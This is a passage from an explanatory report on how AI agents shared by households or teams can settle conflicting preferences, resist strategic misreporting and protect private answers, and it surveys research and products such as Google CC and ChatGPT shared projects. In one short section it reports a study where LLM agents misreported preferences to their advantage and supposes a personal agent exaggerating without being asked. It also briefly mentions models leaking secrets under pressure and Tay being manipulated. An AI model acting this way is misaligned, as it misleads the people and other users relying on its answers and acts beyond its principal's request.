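The system follows the ranking much more reliably, especially with weaker models. Part of the gain comes from the checking program, which runs the same tests used for scoring and lets the model try again. The program added 3 to 6.5 percentage points, about half of the gain for DeepSeek and Qwen but only a small part for Gemini and GPT-4.1 nano.

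The evidence that lower-ranked users benefit is weak. Fan and colleagues say the per-user averages are higher because the mediator tries to include compatible requests. But in all eight results, the average is about 18% of the top-ranked users' authority-weighted score. It would rise in this way even if only the top-ranked users were better served.

In the privacy scenario, no unauthorised user obtained protected text from Harness-MU with any of the four models. But the checking program and the privacy score both look for particular strings of text, so a reply that revealed a secret in other words could pass both. Authorised users also got what they asked for more often. With GPT-4.1 nano, their success rate rose from 25.7% to 58.9%.

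These gains require much more computation. In the privacy tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Harness-MU made 50.6 model calls per scenario, compared with 6.1 for the standard agent, and used 151,600 tokens, compared with 29,800. It still finished 11% sooner because the replies to different users ran in parallel.

All the users were simulated, and Fan and colleagues note that real organisations have ambiguous delegation and informal authority. The design is reasonable for an office with clear responsibilities, but it offers little to Ana, Ben and Chloe, who have equal standing. For them, the mediator would need a different rule, such as one of Lackner's, which a program could apply just as strictly.

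### Weighing people's reasons

The rules so far count people's wishes but not their reasons for them. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) propose that a robot use gradual argumentation to weigh these reasons. Each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1 and can support or attack an option or another argument. The options start with equal scores.

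To find how strong an option is, the robot adds up the strengths of its supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. If the result is *E* and the option's starting score is *t*, the final strength is

t + (1 − t) × E² / (1 + E²) when E is positive, and

t − t × E² / (1 + E²) when it is zero or negative.

In the case study, a robot tests older patients for frailty. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the patient may disagree about whether to repeat it. Suppose the caregiver argues that the robot sometimes measures inaccurately and that patients deserve a second chance, while the patient argues that there isn't enough time. With every score at 0.5, *E* for repeating the test is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Repeating the test then has a final strength of 0.6, against 0.4 for not repeating it, so the robot would repeat it.

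The patient then loses their balance. This supports a new argument, that the patient may fall, and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. The new argument attacks repeating the test, so *E* falls to −0.1. Repeating now scores 0.495 and not repeating 0.505, so the robot changes its decision. In another example, the caregiver gives a strength of 0.9 to their worry about a full waiting room, then lowers it to 0.6 after some cancellations, which again reverses the decision.

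Unlike a weighted vote, this method can respond to such events, and anyone can trace which argument changed the result. But it has the same problem as counting answers. In the first example, the caregiver's side was ahead because it had two arguments and the patient's side had one, all equally strong. If Ana gives three reasons for curry and Ben gives one for pasta, curry wins by 0.75 to 0.25, even if her three reasons make the same point. To prevent this, a designer could merge similar reasons and limit the total strength of each person's arguments.

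Civit and colleagues tested the method without users, by calculating the robot's decision for every combination of a set of arguments drawn from work with health professionals and patients. When the caregiver wanted to repeat the test and the patient didn't, the robot decided against repeating it in 83.2% of 262,144 combinations. Without the arguments about falling, this dropped to 49.5%. The drop shows that these arguments make the robot more cautious, as the designers intended. The percentages don't predict how often the robot would decide this way in a clinic, where some combinations will be far more common than others.

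The paper suggests that a caregiver's medical arguments might deserve higher starting scores but warns that this could favour caregivers at the expense of patients' autonomy. Even with equal starting scores, three caregiver arguments would outweigh a patient whose only argument is "I don't feel safe doing the physical tests". The robot should check that the patient consents to a physical test before it weighs any arguments, rather than count a refusal as one of them.

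### Which rules people accept

Studies of group recommendation ask people to judge choices made for a group, usually of films, television programmes or restaurants. Masthoff's *Group modeling* gave participants the individual ratings of a group of viewers and asked them to choose a sequence of programmes for the group. The participants used several of the rules described above, including averages, averages with a floor, and protection for the least satisfied viewer. They cared about fairness and about not making individual viewers miserable.

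The stakes also matter. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021), a review, reports that people tend to prefer the worst-off rule for choices such as cars, flats and financial services, and averages for restaurants and films. This makes sense because a bad choice of flat affects people for much longer than a bad choice of film. For ordinary dinners, the finding supports using an average, perhaps with a minimum so that no one goes hungry.

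A more recent user study, *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), compared fixed rules with a language model that selected a rule for each group. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the fairness of the model's recommendations at 0.82 on average, significantly higher than for majority voting. Satisfaction was 0.68, just below the 0.70 of one fixed rule. The rule had no overall effect on perceived fairness, but its effect depended on how the group's tastes were divided, so a rule that seems fair to a group with one outlier may seem less fair to an evenly split group.

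This gives some support for choosing a rule to suit the group. But if a model chooses a new rule for each dinner, Ana can't easily tell whether it picked the rule because it suited the situation or because it led to pasta. Ratings of a recommendation are also weak evidence of how people would feel after losing for ten weeks, when a rule that accounts for past losses should matter most.

### Telling people the rule, and when not to choose

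The household should agree on a rule before it knows what the options for dinner are. Once they know the three dishes, Ana benefits from a rule that picks the one with the highest total, while Ben and Chloe benefit from a majority vote. A vote on the rule would then repeat the vote on dinner. If they choose the rule at the start of a month, none of them knows how often they will be in the minority.

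The agent should also tell people when it has used the rule to settle a conflict. For a routine dinner, one sentence is enough: "Pasta won tonight by two votes to one, and the losing vote will count for more next week." In a household of three, even this reveals how people voted, so they should agree beforehand whether votes are open. Reasons such as Ben's stomach can stay private, because Ana only needs to know how the agent reached the result and how to object.

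For an expensive or permanent choice, the agent should explain its decision before acting on it. People may accept the decision more readily if someone in the group explains it. The 2021 review describes research in which groups were more satisfied with a decision when a member, usually the person who had set up the decision task, wrote the explanation.

An agent that must explain its rule has a reason to keep it simple. "Your vote counts for more each time you lose" is easier to understand than the shared costs of Perpetual Consensus. *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* examines two classes of rules that are particularly easy to explain to voters, and how this simplicity limits them. A household might reasonably accept a slightly less proportional rule if everyone can check it.

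The agent should show people the options and let them decide when they haven't agreed on a rule and the common rules give different results. In Du's experiment, models did this reliably when the prompt told them to. The agent should also leave the decision to people when they disagree about who has authority, or when the outcome would be serious and hard to undo. It shouldn't use a vote or a total score to override someone's consent about their own body or private information, such as by serving peanuts to someone who is allergic because two others love them.

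Handing the choice back to the people takes time, and the most persistent person may win the discussion. Things may also stay as they are, which favours whoever likes the current arrangement. When Ashley and Brandon disagreed about the hot water, an agent that declined to choose would have left it at Brandon's 42°C. A household should agree in advance what happens if it can't decide in time. Ana, Ben and Chloe might agree to have soup if they haven't chosen by five o'clock, since none of them rates it below 4 and they can vote again the next day.

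## Can people gain by misreporting what they want?

The dinner calculations so far assumed that everyone's ratings were honest. Under the highest-total rule, curry beat pasta 15 to 14. If Ben rates pasta 8 instead of his honest 6, its total rises to 16, so the agent cooks pasta and Ben avoids the curry, which he rates 1.

His 8 is a strategic answer, one that misstates a person's preference to influence the agent's choice. Other rules can reward false answers too. The last row uses the Borda rule, which gives each person's first choice 2 points, second choice 1 and third choice 0.

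| Rule | Honest result | False answer | New result | What the person gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Curry | Ben rates pasta 8 | Pasta | Ben gets 6 instead of 1 |
| Worst-off | Soup | Ana rates pasta and soup 0 | Curry | Ana gets 10 instead of 4 |
| Ratings multiplied | Soup | Ben rates pasta 7 | Pasta | Ben gets 6 instead of 4 |
| Borda | Pasta | Ana ranks soup first | Soup and pasta tie | Ana gets 3 on average instead of 2 |

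Under the worst-off rule, Ana's false answer gives Ben the dinner he likes least, although the rule exists to protect people in his position.

Once one person exaggerates, the others have a reason to do the same. If everyone gives 10 to their preferred dish and 0 to the other, pasta beats curry by 20 to 10. The highest-total rule then works as a majority vote, and the agent can no longer learn from the scores how strongly anyone feels.

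Rules that give losers more influence later can tempt people to hide what they like. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all love pancakes and each has a weight of 1 under Lackner's Perpetual Consensus. If everyone approves pancakes, the weights stay the same, and Ben and Chloe outvote Ana the following week. If Ana pretends to want only curry, pancakes still win by 2 to 1. She enjoys them, but the agent records a loss for her. Her weight rises to 2 and the others' fall to 0.5 each, so she gets curry a week earlier than if she had told the truth.

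### Repeating an honest answer

Ana can also gain without lying. Suppose the agent cooks whatever most messages ask for. If Ben and Chloe each write "mild" once and Ana writes "spicy" three times, spicy wins 3 to 2. The most frequent answerer dominates again, but Ana is now answering more often on purpose, and Ben and Chloe have to send more messages to keep up.

In 2016, pranksters exploited Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who wrote to it, and within a day it was mixing racist comments into its posts. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) points to both the extreme content and the extreme number of the pranksters' messages. The method it proposes is aimed at extreme content, not repetition.

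Estimating each person's taste separately removes most, but not all, of the gain from repeating an answer. In the earlier example with Beta estimates, the household average for spicy was 0.46. If Ana sent another 73 "spicy" answers, her own estimate would rise from 0.83 to 0.97, which would push the average just above one half. The agent can prevent this by accepting only one answer per person per dinner, as long as Ana can't answer from a second account.

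### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that no rule can remove the problem entirely. His theorem covers any procedure that turns people's answers into one outcome without using chance. Suppose that at least three outcomes are possible, that people may have any preferences among them, and that no single person can always dictate the result. Then someone can have preferences for which the best answer depends on what the others say, so that person has to guess the other answers before choosing their own. The theorem applies to ratings as well as rankings.

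It has two exceptions. If one person decides alone, that person has no reason to misreport. If only two outcomes are possible, such as spicy or mild food for a single dinner, nobody gains by voting against their own taste in an ordinary majority vote. But over two weeks there are four possible menus, and if this week's result affects next week's weights, people may again gain by misreporting, as Ana did with the pancakes.

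Using chance doesn't help much. Gibbard showed in 1978 that a procedure with a random element resists misreporting only if it is a lottery among rules that are each either controlled by one person or limited to two outcomes. For example, the agent could draw a name each evening and cook that person's favourite. Everyone would then have a reason to name their true favourite, but the household would never eat soup, which is nobody's favourite, even when it was the best compromise.

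The theorem doesn't show that people will lie, or how often they could gain by lying. A false answer can also backfire. If Ana wrongly expects pasta to win under the highest-total rule, she might rate soup 10 to block it. Soup then wins with 19, and she gets a dinner whose true rating for her is 4, instead of the curry that would have won if she had answered honestly.

### Making a misleading choice costly

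One way around the theorem is to learn from choices that affect the person who makes them. This idea comes from research on assistance games. In the basic version, a robot tries to maximise one person's payoff without knowing what that person wants. The two share a goal, so the person has no reason to mislead the robot. Recent theory still uses this version, for example *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026).

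An earlier paper with the same main title as the one that discusses Tay, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extends the game to several people:

1. Each of N people has private preferences, which the robot can't see.
2. The people act first, and each gets a payoff from what they do.
3. The robot infers their preferences from their actions.
4. The robot acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs.

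The robot maximizes the total payoff, but each person wants the highest payoff for themselves, so people may act misleadingly in step 2. Researchers showed this in a small simulated grid world, where a robot inferred one set of preferences from the combined movements of two people. The second person did best by moving honestly when the two had an interest in common, but when they had none, the second person did better by taking a route they wouldn't have chosen alone. A computer can find such a route quickly, so people can't count on manipulation being too hard to work out.

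In the paper's "bandit apprentice" game, people choose repeatedly from a fixed list of options. The robot sees each choice but not its payoff. In the household, each person chooses the shared dinner on T nights, and then the agent chooses one dinner. If Chloe picks soup to mislead the agent, she has to eat soup that night.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that choosing one's favourite less than a fraction *g* of the time is worse than always choosing it if

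T > R / ((1 − g) × D)

where *R* is the payoff from the favourite and *D* is the gap between it and the next-best option. The misleading choices cost more than (1 − g) × T × D altogether, while the agent's one dinner can't be worth more than R.

If the agent goes by each person's most frequent choice, Chloe has to choose falsely at least half the time to fool it. She rates pasta 6 and soup 5, so T, the number of nights each person chooses, must exceed 6 / (0.5 × 1) = 12. With 13 nights each, she would lose at least 7 points by fooling the agent, more than the agent's dinner could give her. But the household would then spend 39 dinners teaching the agent to choose one. The formula gives more nights than necessary here because Chloe's best and worst dinners differ by only 2 points. With these ratings, five nights each would be enough to keep all three people honest.

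The later paper turns this into a general condition. Each person cares about

β × (payoff from their own action) + (payoff from the robot's action)

where β is the importance of the direct results of their own action relative to the robot's. The paper calls a game sufficiently collegial if people obtain a large enough share of their payoffs through their own actions. If payoffs are whole numbers no greater than *M*, then β > M is enough to give everyone a best course of action that doesn't depend on the others, whatever method the robot uses.

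In the simplest case, where each person acts once and payoffs are whole numbers, a misleading action loses the person at least β and gains them at most M. Nobody can benefit from misleading the agent if β is greater than M. With ratings up to 10, this means a person's own dinner would have to matter to them more than ten times as much as the one the agent cooks. If payoffs aren't whole numbers, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best options, so it may have to be very large if someone's two favourite dishes are nearly tied.

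A smaller β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting for one of three options, with ties broken at random and each person's payoffs adding up to 1. If the other two people split their votes between your second and third choices, voting for your favourite produces a three-way tie worth one third on average. You do better by switching to your second choice if it is worth more than one third, which is true for a third of all possible preferences. If you also receive whatever you vote for, with β = 1, switching is better for only one ninth of them. The earlier paper reports a smaller reduction for a similar comparison, so the exact benefit is uncertain. In the later paper's grid-world simulation, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100.

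Honest choices also leave out much of what the agent needs to know. In an example from the later paper, one person's payoffs from three options are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second option has the highest total payoff, but neither person would choose it. The proposed remedy is to let each person have an option only the first time they choose it, so that they gradually reveal a full ranking. The robot then picks by lottery, favouring options that people chose early. Apart from a chance of stopping early with a random option, it would cook pasta with 42% probability, curry with 30% and soup with 27%.

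### Answers that cost nothing

When Ben types "8", he doesn't have to eat anything, so his answer has no direct result. This makes β zero, and the collegial condition fails. The 2020 results therefore protect an agent that watches people make real choices, but not one that only asks questions.

The agent could give answers consequences by also using them to choose dinner when people eat alone. If Ana claims that soup is her favourite, she will get soup on her nights alone. This discourages false rankings, but not exaggeration. Ben's 8 leaves pasta first, soup second and curry third, as his honest ratings did, so the dinners he eats alone don't change.

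Social consequences might also discourage misreporting. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay wouldn't have gone wrong if it had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for offensive messages. Ben may hesitate to claim an 8 if Ana will see it. But showing people each other's answers can also make them conform (see the section on whom to ask).

Checking answers against behaviour also has limits, because people adjust their behaviour once they know that a system learns from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people use a music player. The researchers told some of them that the algorithm mainly paid attention to "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it mainly paid attention to listening time. The first group used the buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants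 said they adapt their behaviour to algorithms in everyday life. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

These people were trying to improve their own recommendations, not to beat anyone else. But the experiment shows that an agent can't treat behaviour as a neutral check on what people say. If Ben knows that the agent watches his plate, he can leave some curry on it deliberately. Leftovers that don't match what he said may also mean only that he wasn't hungry, so the agent should ask about them before concluding that he lied.

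### Rules that leave less to gain

Asking for rankings instead of ratings stops Ben from inflating a number, but people can still give a false order. *Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a setting close to clarifying questions. A voting centre using the Borda rule asks one person at a time to compare two options, and announces after each answer which options can still win. Suppose Ben and Chloe have finished and Ana learns that curry can no longer win. When the centre asks her "curry or soup?", she should say "soup", even though she prefers curry, to give soup a chance against pasta.

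The centre makes this harder by working out what each person's earlier answers imply. Someone who has put curry above soup and soup above pasta can't later put pasta above curry. A "careful" version of the centre asks questions people could exploit only when it has no others left. In simulations on four sets of real preference data, voters who lied whenever it helped them found few opportunities and had little effect on the result. The careful centre reduced manipulation further but needed more questions. A household agent could take the simpler precaution of not announcing which option is winning until everyone has answered.

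When the options lie on a scale, choosing the median answer can keep people from gaining by misreporting. Suppose an agent is deciding how spicy to make a shared dinner, and Ana's ideal is 8 out of 10, Ben's is 2 and Chloe's is 3. If the agent takes the average, 4.3, Ben can lower it to 3.7 by claiming to want 0. If it takes the median, 3, claiming 0 changes nothing. Ben could move the median only by answering above 3, which would make the dinner worse for him. This result requires that each person has one ideal spice level and likes a dish less the further it is from that level. The median also ignores how strongly people feel, so Ana would get the same dinner however much she disliked mild food.

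*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies a median to the training of AI systems on several people's judgements. It shows that one strategic person can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. But with *k* people, a method under which nobody ever gains by misreporting achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total in the worst case. For example, an agent that always follows Ana would cook curry even if she rated it only slightly above pasta and the other two couldn't eat it.

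Their compromise estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the outcome, with an allowance for uncertainty. The upper limit on what someone can gain by lying roughly halves when each person answers four times as many questions. The result also approaches the best total as the number of people grows, but that guarantees little for a household of three. The guarantees also assume that the system can change each feature without affecting the others, which is often impossible in cooking.

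Turn-taking avoids the problem more simply. If Ana chooses on a fixed night, nothing Ben says can change her choice, and she has no reason to pick a dinner she doesn't want. The agent also doesn't need anyone's ratings. In the earlier three-week example, taking turns gave the household only 2 points less than always cooking the curry.

Another option is to give each person a budget of influence points. If Ben has 20 points for a month of dinners, he can't claim that every dinner is vital. He can still save points by staying quiet when he expects pasta to win anyway, which is a variant of the pancake trick.

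Payments can remove the incentive to lie. In a well-known design, each person pays for the loss that their answer causes the others. Without Ben, the agent would cook curry, which the other two rate 14 in total. If his false 8 switches the dinner to pasta, their total falls to 8, so he owes 6 points. He prefers pasta to curry by only 5 points, so lying would leave him 1 point worse off. But Ana would owe 7 points for her curry even though she answered honestly, because Ben and Chloe would otherwise have had pasta. The household would also need some way to turn points into money or chores, and a payment means less to a richer person. Kleine Buening and colleagues say such payments are often impractical.

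*Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes using decoys to discourage misreporting. A planner sends each person several versions of the situation and says that only one is real, so people can't tell whether overstating or understating would help them. The argument assumes that people judge each answer by its worst possible result. A household agent could similarly ask for ratings of several menus when it plans to use only one, but this would require more questions and might reduce trust.

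### When another AI agent answers

People may increasingly have their own AI agents answer for them, and some models can already misreport strategically. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested LLM agents on procedures that use participants' stated preferences to assign limited places. An exploratory analysis suggested that the agents understood the Boston mechanism, which can reward false rankings, and misreported to their advantage. Misreporting often left them worse off under EADA, a more complicated procedure. If Ana's personal agent learns the household's rule, it might exaggerate how much she likes curry without her asking it to.

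Little research covers how an agent that serves several people deals with strategic answers. In Muses-Bench, Yang and colleagues fix everyone's preferences in advance, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether simulated users could gain by misstating them. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this with real households or teams.

### Would people who live together lie?

Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe care about one another and have to get along tomorrow, affection alone may not stop Ben from lying when the honest totals are this close. His false 8 gains him 5 points and Chloe 2, but it takes 8 from Ana. If he values the others' points as much as his own, he has no reason to lie. If he values them less than five-sixths as much as his own, he still benefits from lying, unless he dislikes lying or fears that Ana will find out.

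Voting experiments suggest that many people don't take every opportunity to manipulate. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) describes a study of online voting by Meir and colleagues that sorted participants into three types, only one of which voted strategically. According to *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024), some participants in that research stuck to their true preference, while others voted for the leading candidates even when they preferred someone else. These were controlled experiments, not decisions among people who share a home.

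Scheduling polls are closer to everyday group decisions. Zou and colleagues analysed 345,000 open polls on Doodle, where people can see each other's votes, and found that votes tended to agree with earlier ones. *Togedule* (2025) reports that very popular and very unpopular times had higher response rates in open polls than in hidden ones, possibly because people want to look flexible and can agree to an unpopular time without expecting to have to attend. In *Understanding Group Event Scheduling via the OutWithFriendz Mobile Application* (2017), later voters also agreed more closely with the votes they could see, and they accepted fewer options. These studies don't show how many answers were false, since people's calendars may have matched.

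People at home may misstate their wishes to please others as well as to get their own way. Asking questions privately spares Chloe the pressure to agree, but it also keeps Ben from seeing how far he needs to exaggerate. If the agent shares the answers afterwards, Ben has more reason to be honest, but Chloe may go back to agreeing out of politeness.

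## What do shared assistants in use today do with different people's answers?

Google's CC closely resembles the dinner-planning agent that Ana, Ben and Chloe share. It began as an assistant for one person. In September 2026, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced that Google Labs, which runs Google's experimental products, was opening CC to groups, starting with households. CC is still an experiment, and only adults in the United States can join.

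### Google CC

Up to six people can belong to a group that uses CC, Google's experimental AI assistant. CC has its own Google account, and members share emails, files and calendars with it much as they would with a friend (Oberoi, 2026, *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern*). CC can access only what each member chooses to share. It can fill in school forms, write shopping lists and plan a week's meals, but it doesn't submit forms or make payments by itself.

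If Google's CC is missing a detail, it asks. The answer then goes into a memory for the group, according to Mynavi News' *Google「CC」を家族向けAIエージェントに刷新、予定やタスクを最大6人で共有* (2026). CC also separates household information, such as favourite restaurants, from personal details, such as dietary needs, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Labs Launches CC, An AI Agent Built To Help Families* (2026). A Russian report, *Google Labs превратила ИИ-агента в семейного советника* (2026), also lists food preferences as personal.

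This separation could prevent some of the storage errors described earlier, but only if CC sorts each answer correctly. Suppose CC asks which takeaway the family likes, and Ana names a Thai restaurant. If CC saves this as the household's favourite, it has recorded a preference for Ben and Chloe without asking them. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues more generally that controlling who can read or write a memory doesn't determine which memories should be shared.

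Press reports on the launch describe CC's features but don't mention a rule for disagreements. The closest is a Mynavi News report that CC updates the family's schedule from the latest information. That works well when football practice moves to five o'clock. If CC treated meal plans the same way, Ben's later request for a mild week would overwrite Ana's for a spicy one. The reports don't show whether CC would do this, ask them both, or choose in some other way.

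Children can't be members, so CC learns what they want from adults. If a father wrongly tells CC that his daughter hates mushrooms, she has no account she can use to correct him.

Members may also reveal more than they intend. Every morning, CC sends the whole group one summary of who needs to be where (Lilly, 2026, *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos*). If Chloe forwards an email from a clinic so that CC will remind her of an appointment, the others might read about the appointment in the summary.

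Such information may be hard to take back. For the earlier, single-user CC, Google Labs' *Get ahead of your day with CC* warned that deleting an email from Gmail didn't necessarily remove its contents from CC's memory, and that users had to disconnect from the service to clear their data fully. In a group, Google also has to decide what happens to the household memory when one member disconnects, since her old answers may already be part of everyone's meal plan.

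### ChatGPT shared projects

A ChatGPT project holds chats, files and written instructions. OpenAI introduced shared projects for business customers in September 2025 (*More ways to work with your team and tools in ChatGPT*, 2025) and now offers them on its free plan too.

OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that a shared project has its own memory, separate from its members' personal memories. In a project Ana shares with Ben, ChatGPT can't use or reveal anything she told it elsewhere, such as that she likes spicy food. But anything she adds to the project may appear in responses that Ben can see.

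Members with chat access can use the project, and those with edit access can also change its instructions and files. The owner decides who gets which access. In the office example, suppose the manager owns the project and writes "Keep the weekly report to one page" in its instructions. Engineers with only chat access can ask for three pages in their own chats, but they can't change the instruction for everyone. If they have edit access, either of them can rewrite it. The team may never have discussed who should decide the report's length, but the access settings give some people more influence over it.

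In a shared ChatGPT project, people can't write in the same chat at the same time. Each chat shows who created it, and another member can continue it in a separate branch, so people can fairly easily see who said what. But ChatGPT can also draw on other chats in the project, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether the model is given the names of the people who wrote them.

Members can't check this because a project has no list of what ChatGPT remembers. If the manager's chat misstates what an engineer wants, the engineer has no memory entry to correct. To stop ChatGPT from using a conversation, someone has to delete the chat or, where the settings allow, move it elsewhere. Members can delete their own chats.

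On personal accounts, OpenAI may use a shared project's data to improve its models only if the owner and every contributor have allowed it. OpenAI gives no comparable rule for members who want different things from the assistant. Project instructions override a person's own custom instructions, but this doesn't settle a disagreement over what the project instructions should be.

Anthropic offers similar access levels for projects that colleagues share in its Claude assistant. Some members can only see the instructions and chat in the project, while others can also edit it. As in ChatGPT, these rights determine who may change the shared material, not whose preference should count.

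### Google Home

Ask Home, a feature in the Google Home app, remembers preferences. A separate Google Home feature, the Gemini for Home voice assistant, can recognise people who speak to it.

According to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*, the feature can save information about "you or your household". Apart from the initial set-up, it saves something only when a user requests or confirms it, which gives the user a chance to catch a mistake. Anyone with access can later ask "What do you remember?" In Google's example, a user saves blue as a favourite colour and then asks for the living-room lights in "my favorite color".

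That request is harder to handle with two people. If Ben has saved green as his favourite, Ask Home has to identify whether he or Ana is asking. Even if it can, Ana may be in the same room and dislike green. Google doesn't explain whether the feature keeps a separate favourite for each person or how it handles a lamp they share. Google also lets only adult administrators use anything beyond quick search, so other people's preferences reach Ask Home only through an administrator, much like the preferences of "passengers" in the smart-home studies.

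Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists settings for recognising voices and faces, and recognition affects what people may see or hear. Household managers can let only people whose voices the system recognises search the home's camera history. By default, the assistant filters sensitive responses for guests, and it always filters them for children it recognises.

Other choices apply to the whole home. For example, everyone hears the same assistant voice. Once someone switches the home from the older Google Assistant to Gemini, everyone gets Gemini and the home can't switch back. Google doesn't describe a step in which the other members agree to the switch.

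The table compares the three products. The entries for CC come from press reports, and the others come from the companies' help pages.

| | Google CC | ChatGPT shared projects | Google Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose memory is it? | The group's, with personal details kept separate | The project's | One for "you or your household" |
| Who can change it? | Members choose what to share; editing rights unclear | Owner and editors change instructions and files; members can delete their own chats | Adult administrators |
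| How can people tell who is speaking, or how does the assistant? | Not described in detail; members have their own Google accounts | Each chat shows its creator | Voice and face recognition on some devices |
| What happens when preferences conflict? | No rule described | No rule for members' preferences | No rule for members' preferences |

### Developers' rules for several users

The companies that develop these models also publish general rules for the models' behavior. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions and a developer's above a user's. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

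If Ana and Ben both write as users, applying this rule literally would let whoever wrote last overrule the other. A developer could avoid this by telling the model that they are different people and how to decide between them.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets the operator, the business or person who deploys the model, tell it how to prioritise different users. For example, one user might have authority over a project's design and another over its budget. This fits the office example well because authority can depend on the subject, but it is less helpful for three people of equal standing. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

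Some research systems include a rule for handling conflicting memories. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) presents a system that stores team and individual memories and gives priority to those that are valid under the team's current consensus. This rule would suit a household that has already agreed on mild food on weeknights, but it can't help before the household agrees.

### Telling one person what another said

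An agent that settles conflicts openly may have to reveal what someone told it in private. Suppose Ana writes "spicy" in the family chat and Ben writes "mild". Chloe answers "mild" in a private message and asks the agent not to tell Ana. The household has agreed to majority votes, so the agent cooks mild food, but explaining the vote to Ana could reveal Chloe's answer.

Ana can now work out Chloe's answer, even though the agent didn't mention Chloe. Ana knows the rule, her own vote and Ben's, and mild could have won only if Chloe voted for it. If Ana and Ben had both chosen mild, they couldn't have worked out Chloe's answer from the same dinner.

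A private answer is therefore easiest to deduce when it decides the result. Unfortunately, the agent also has the most reason to ask in those cases.

The agent could hide Chloe's vote by sometimes ignoring the majority, but this works poorly. Suppose Ana thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Chloe wants mild food, and the agent follows the majority 80% of the time. When Ana sees a mild dinner, she can calculate the chance that Chloe voted for it as

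(0.67 × 0.8) / (0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.2) ≈ 0.89

Ana is still nearly certain, and the household gets the wrong dinner one night in five. Larger groups offer better protection because, in a team of 30, "most people preferred the shorter report" usually reveals little about any one person.

Clarifying questions can also reveal what someone said in private. If Chloe complains privately about spicy weeknights and the agent immediately asks Ana whether she could accept mild food from Monday to Thursday, Ana may guess that Chloe complained. The agent could make the connection less obvious by asking everyone the same question at a regular time.

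Reasons are easier to keep private than votes. Chloe might want mild food because of a medicine she hasn't told the others about. They can work out her vote from the result, but not her reason. When she answers, the agent could ask separately whether it may share her answer and whether it may share her reason. It should also warn her that, in a household of three, the others may deduce her answer anyway, so that she can decide whether she wants her answer to count.

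If Chloe says no, the agent has to leave her answer out and may cook a dinner she doesn't want. It could suggest soup to everyone as a compromise, but Chloe should agree first, because the suggestion might prompt questions. The agent can withhold Chloe's reason to protect her privacy, but it shouldn't claim that the household has run out of chilli, because that would give Ana a false account of the decision.

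Protecting Chloe can conflict with avoiding silent arbitration, because Ana may be unable to tell whether the agent is protecting Chloe or has quietly taken Ben's side. The household can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand whether votes and reasons are open to everyone.

### Access rights for shared memories

The privacy tests in Muses-Bench showed that models sometimes reveal secrets under pressure, so some researchers prefer to control access in ordinary software. *AIM* (2026) describes a memory system that leaves out other users' private entries when it searches for information. If Chloe has marked an entry as private, the model that answers Ana never receives it and so can't leak it.

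But keeping Chloe's wish private also means the model can't take it into account when Ana asks it to plan a shared dinner.

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible system for organisations in which several people use several specialised agents. It has a private memory for each user and a shared memory. Every entry carries a fixed record of who contributed it, when, which agents helped produce it and which resources they used, such as databases or outside services.

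Before an agent uses an entry to help someone, the system makes two checks:

1. The person must currently have access to every agent that helped produce the entry.
2. The agent must currently have access to every resource used to produce it.

Suppose an agent consults the staff database to answer the manager's question and saves a note in the shared memory. If an engineer later asks something similar through an agent that can't use that database, the system withholds the note. The system checks current permissions each time, so if the company gives the engineer's agent access to the database, the engineer can benefit from the note, as long as he is also allowed to use the agent that wrote it. If the company withdraws that access, the system withholds the note again.

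Rezazadeh and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings using GPT-4o. In the first, five users with full access asked questions about news articles, and some of their questions overlapped. Average accuracy with shared memory stayed above 90%, about the same as or slightly better than with separate memories. Sharing reduced searches and other calls to resources by up to 61% when half of the questions overlapped, and by 59% when 75% overlapped.

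The second setting had 200 invented business projects and four users with different roles. Only the strategy director could consult every agent. Sharing again reduced calls to resources. The projects had no correct answers to compare the advice with, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advice was good.

In the third, the researchers granted and then withdrew permissions while five users asked science questions. Accuracy rose as users gained access and fell as they lost it, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use at the time. This is encouraging evidence for the access checks but weaker evidence for privacy as a whole, because a language model also decides what to write in the shared memory and may leave in a private detail. The researchers acknowledge that the model's errors can occasionally cause breaches.

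None of these experiments involved conflicting preferences, and the system as tested would handle them poorly. The researchers told the model to keep shared entries useful to everyone and to remove details about particular users. So Ben's answer, "mild," would either stay in his private memory, where an agent helping Ana couldn't find it, or enter the shared memory without his name.

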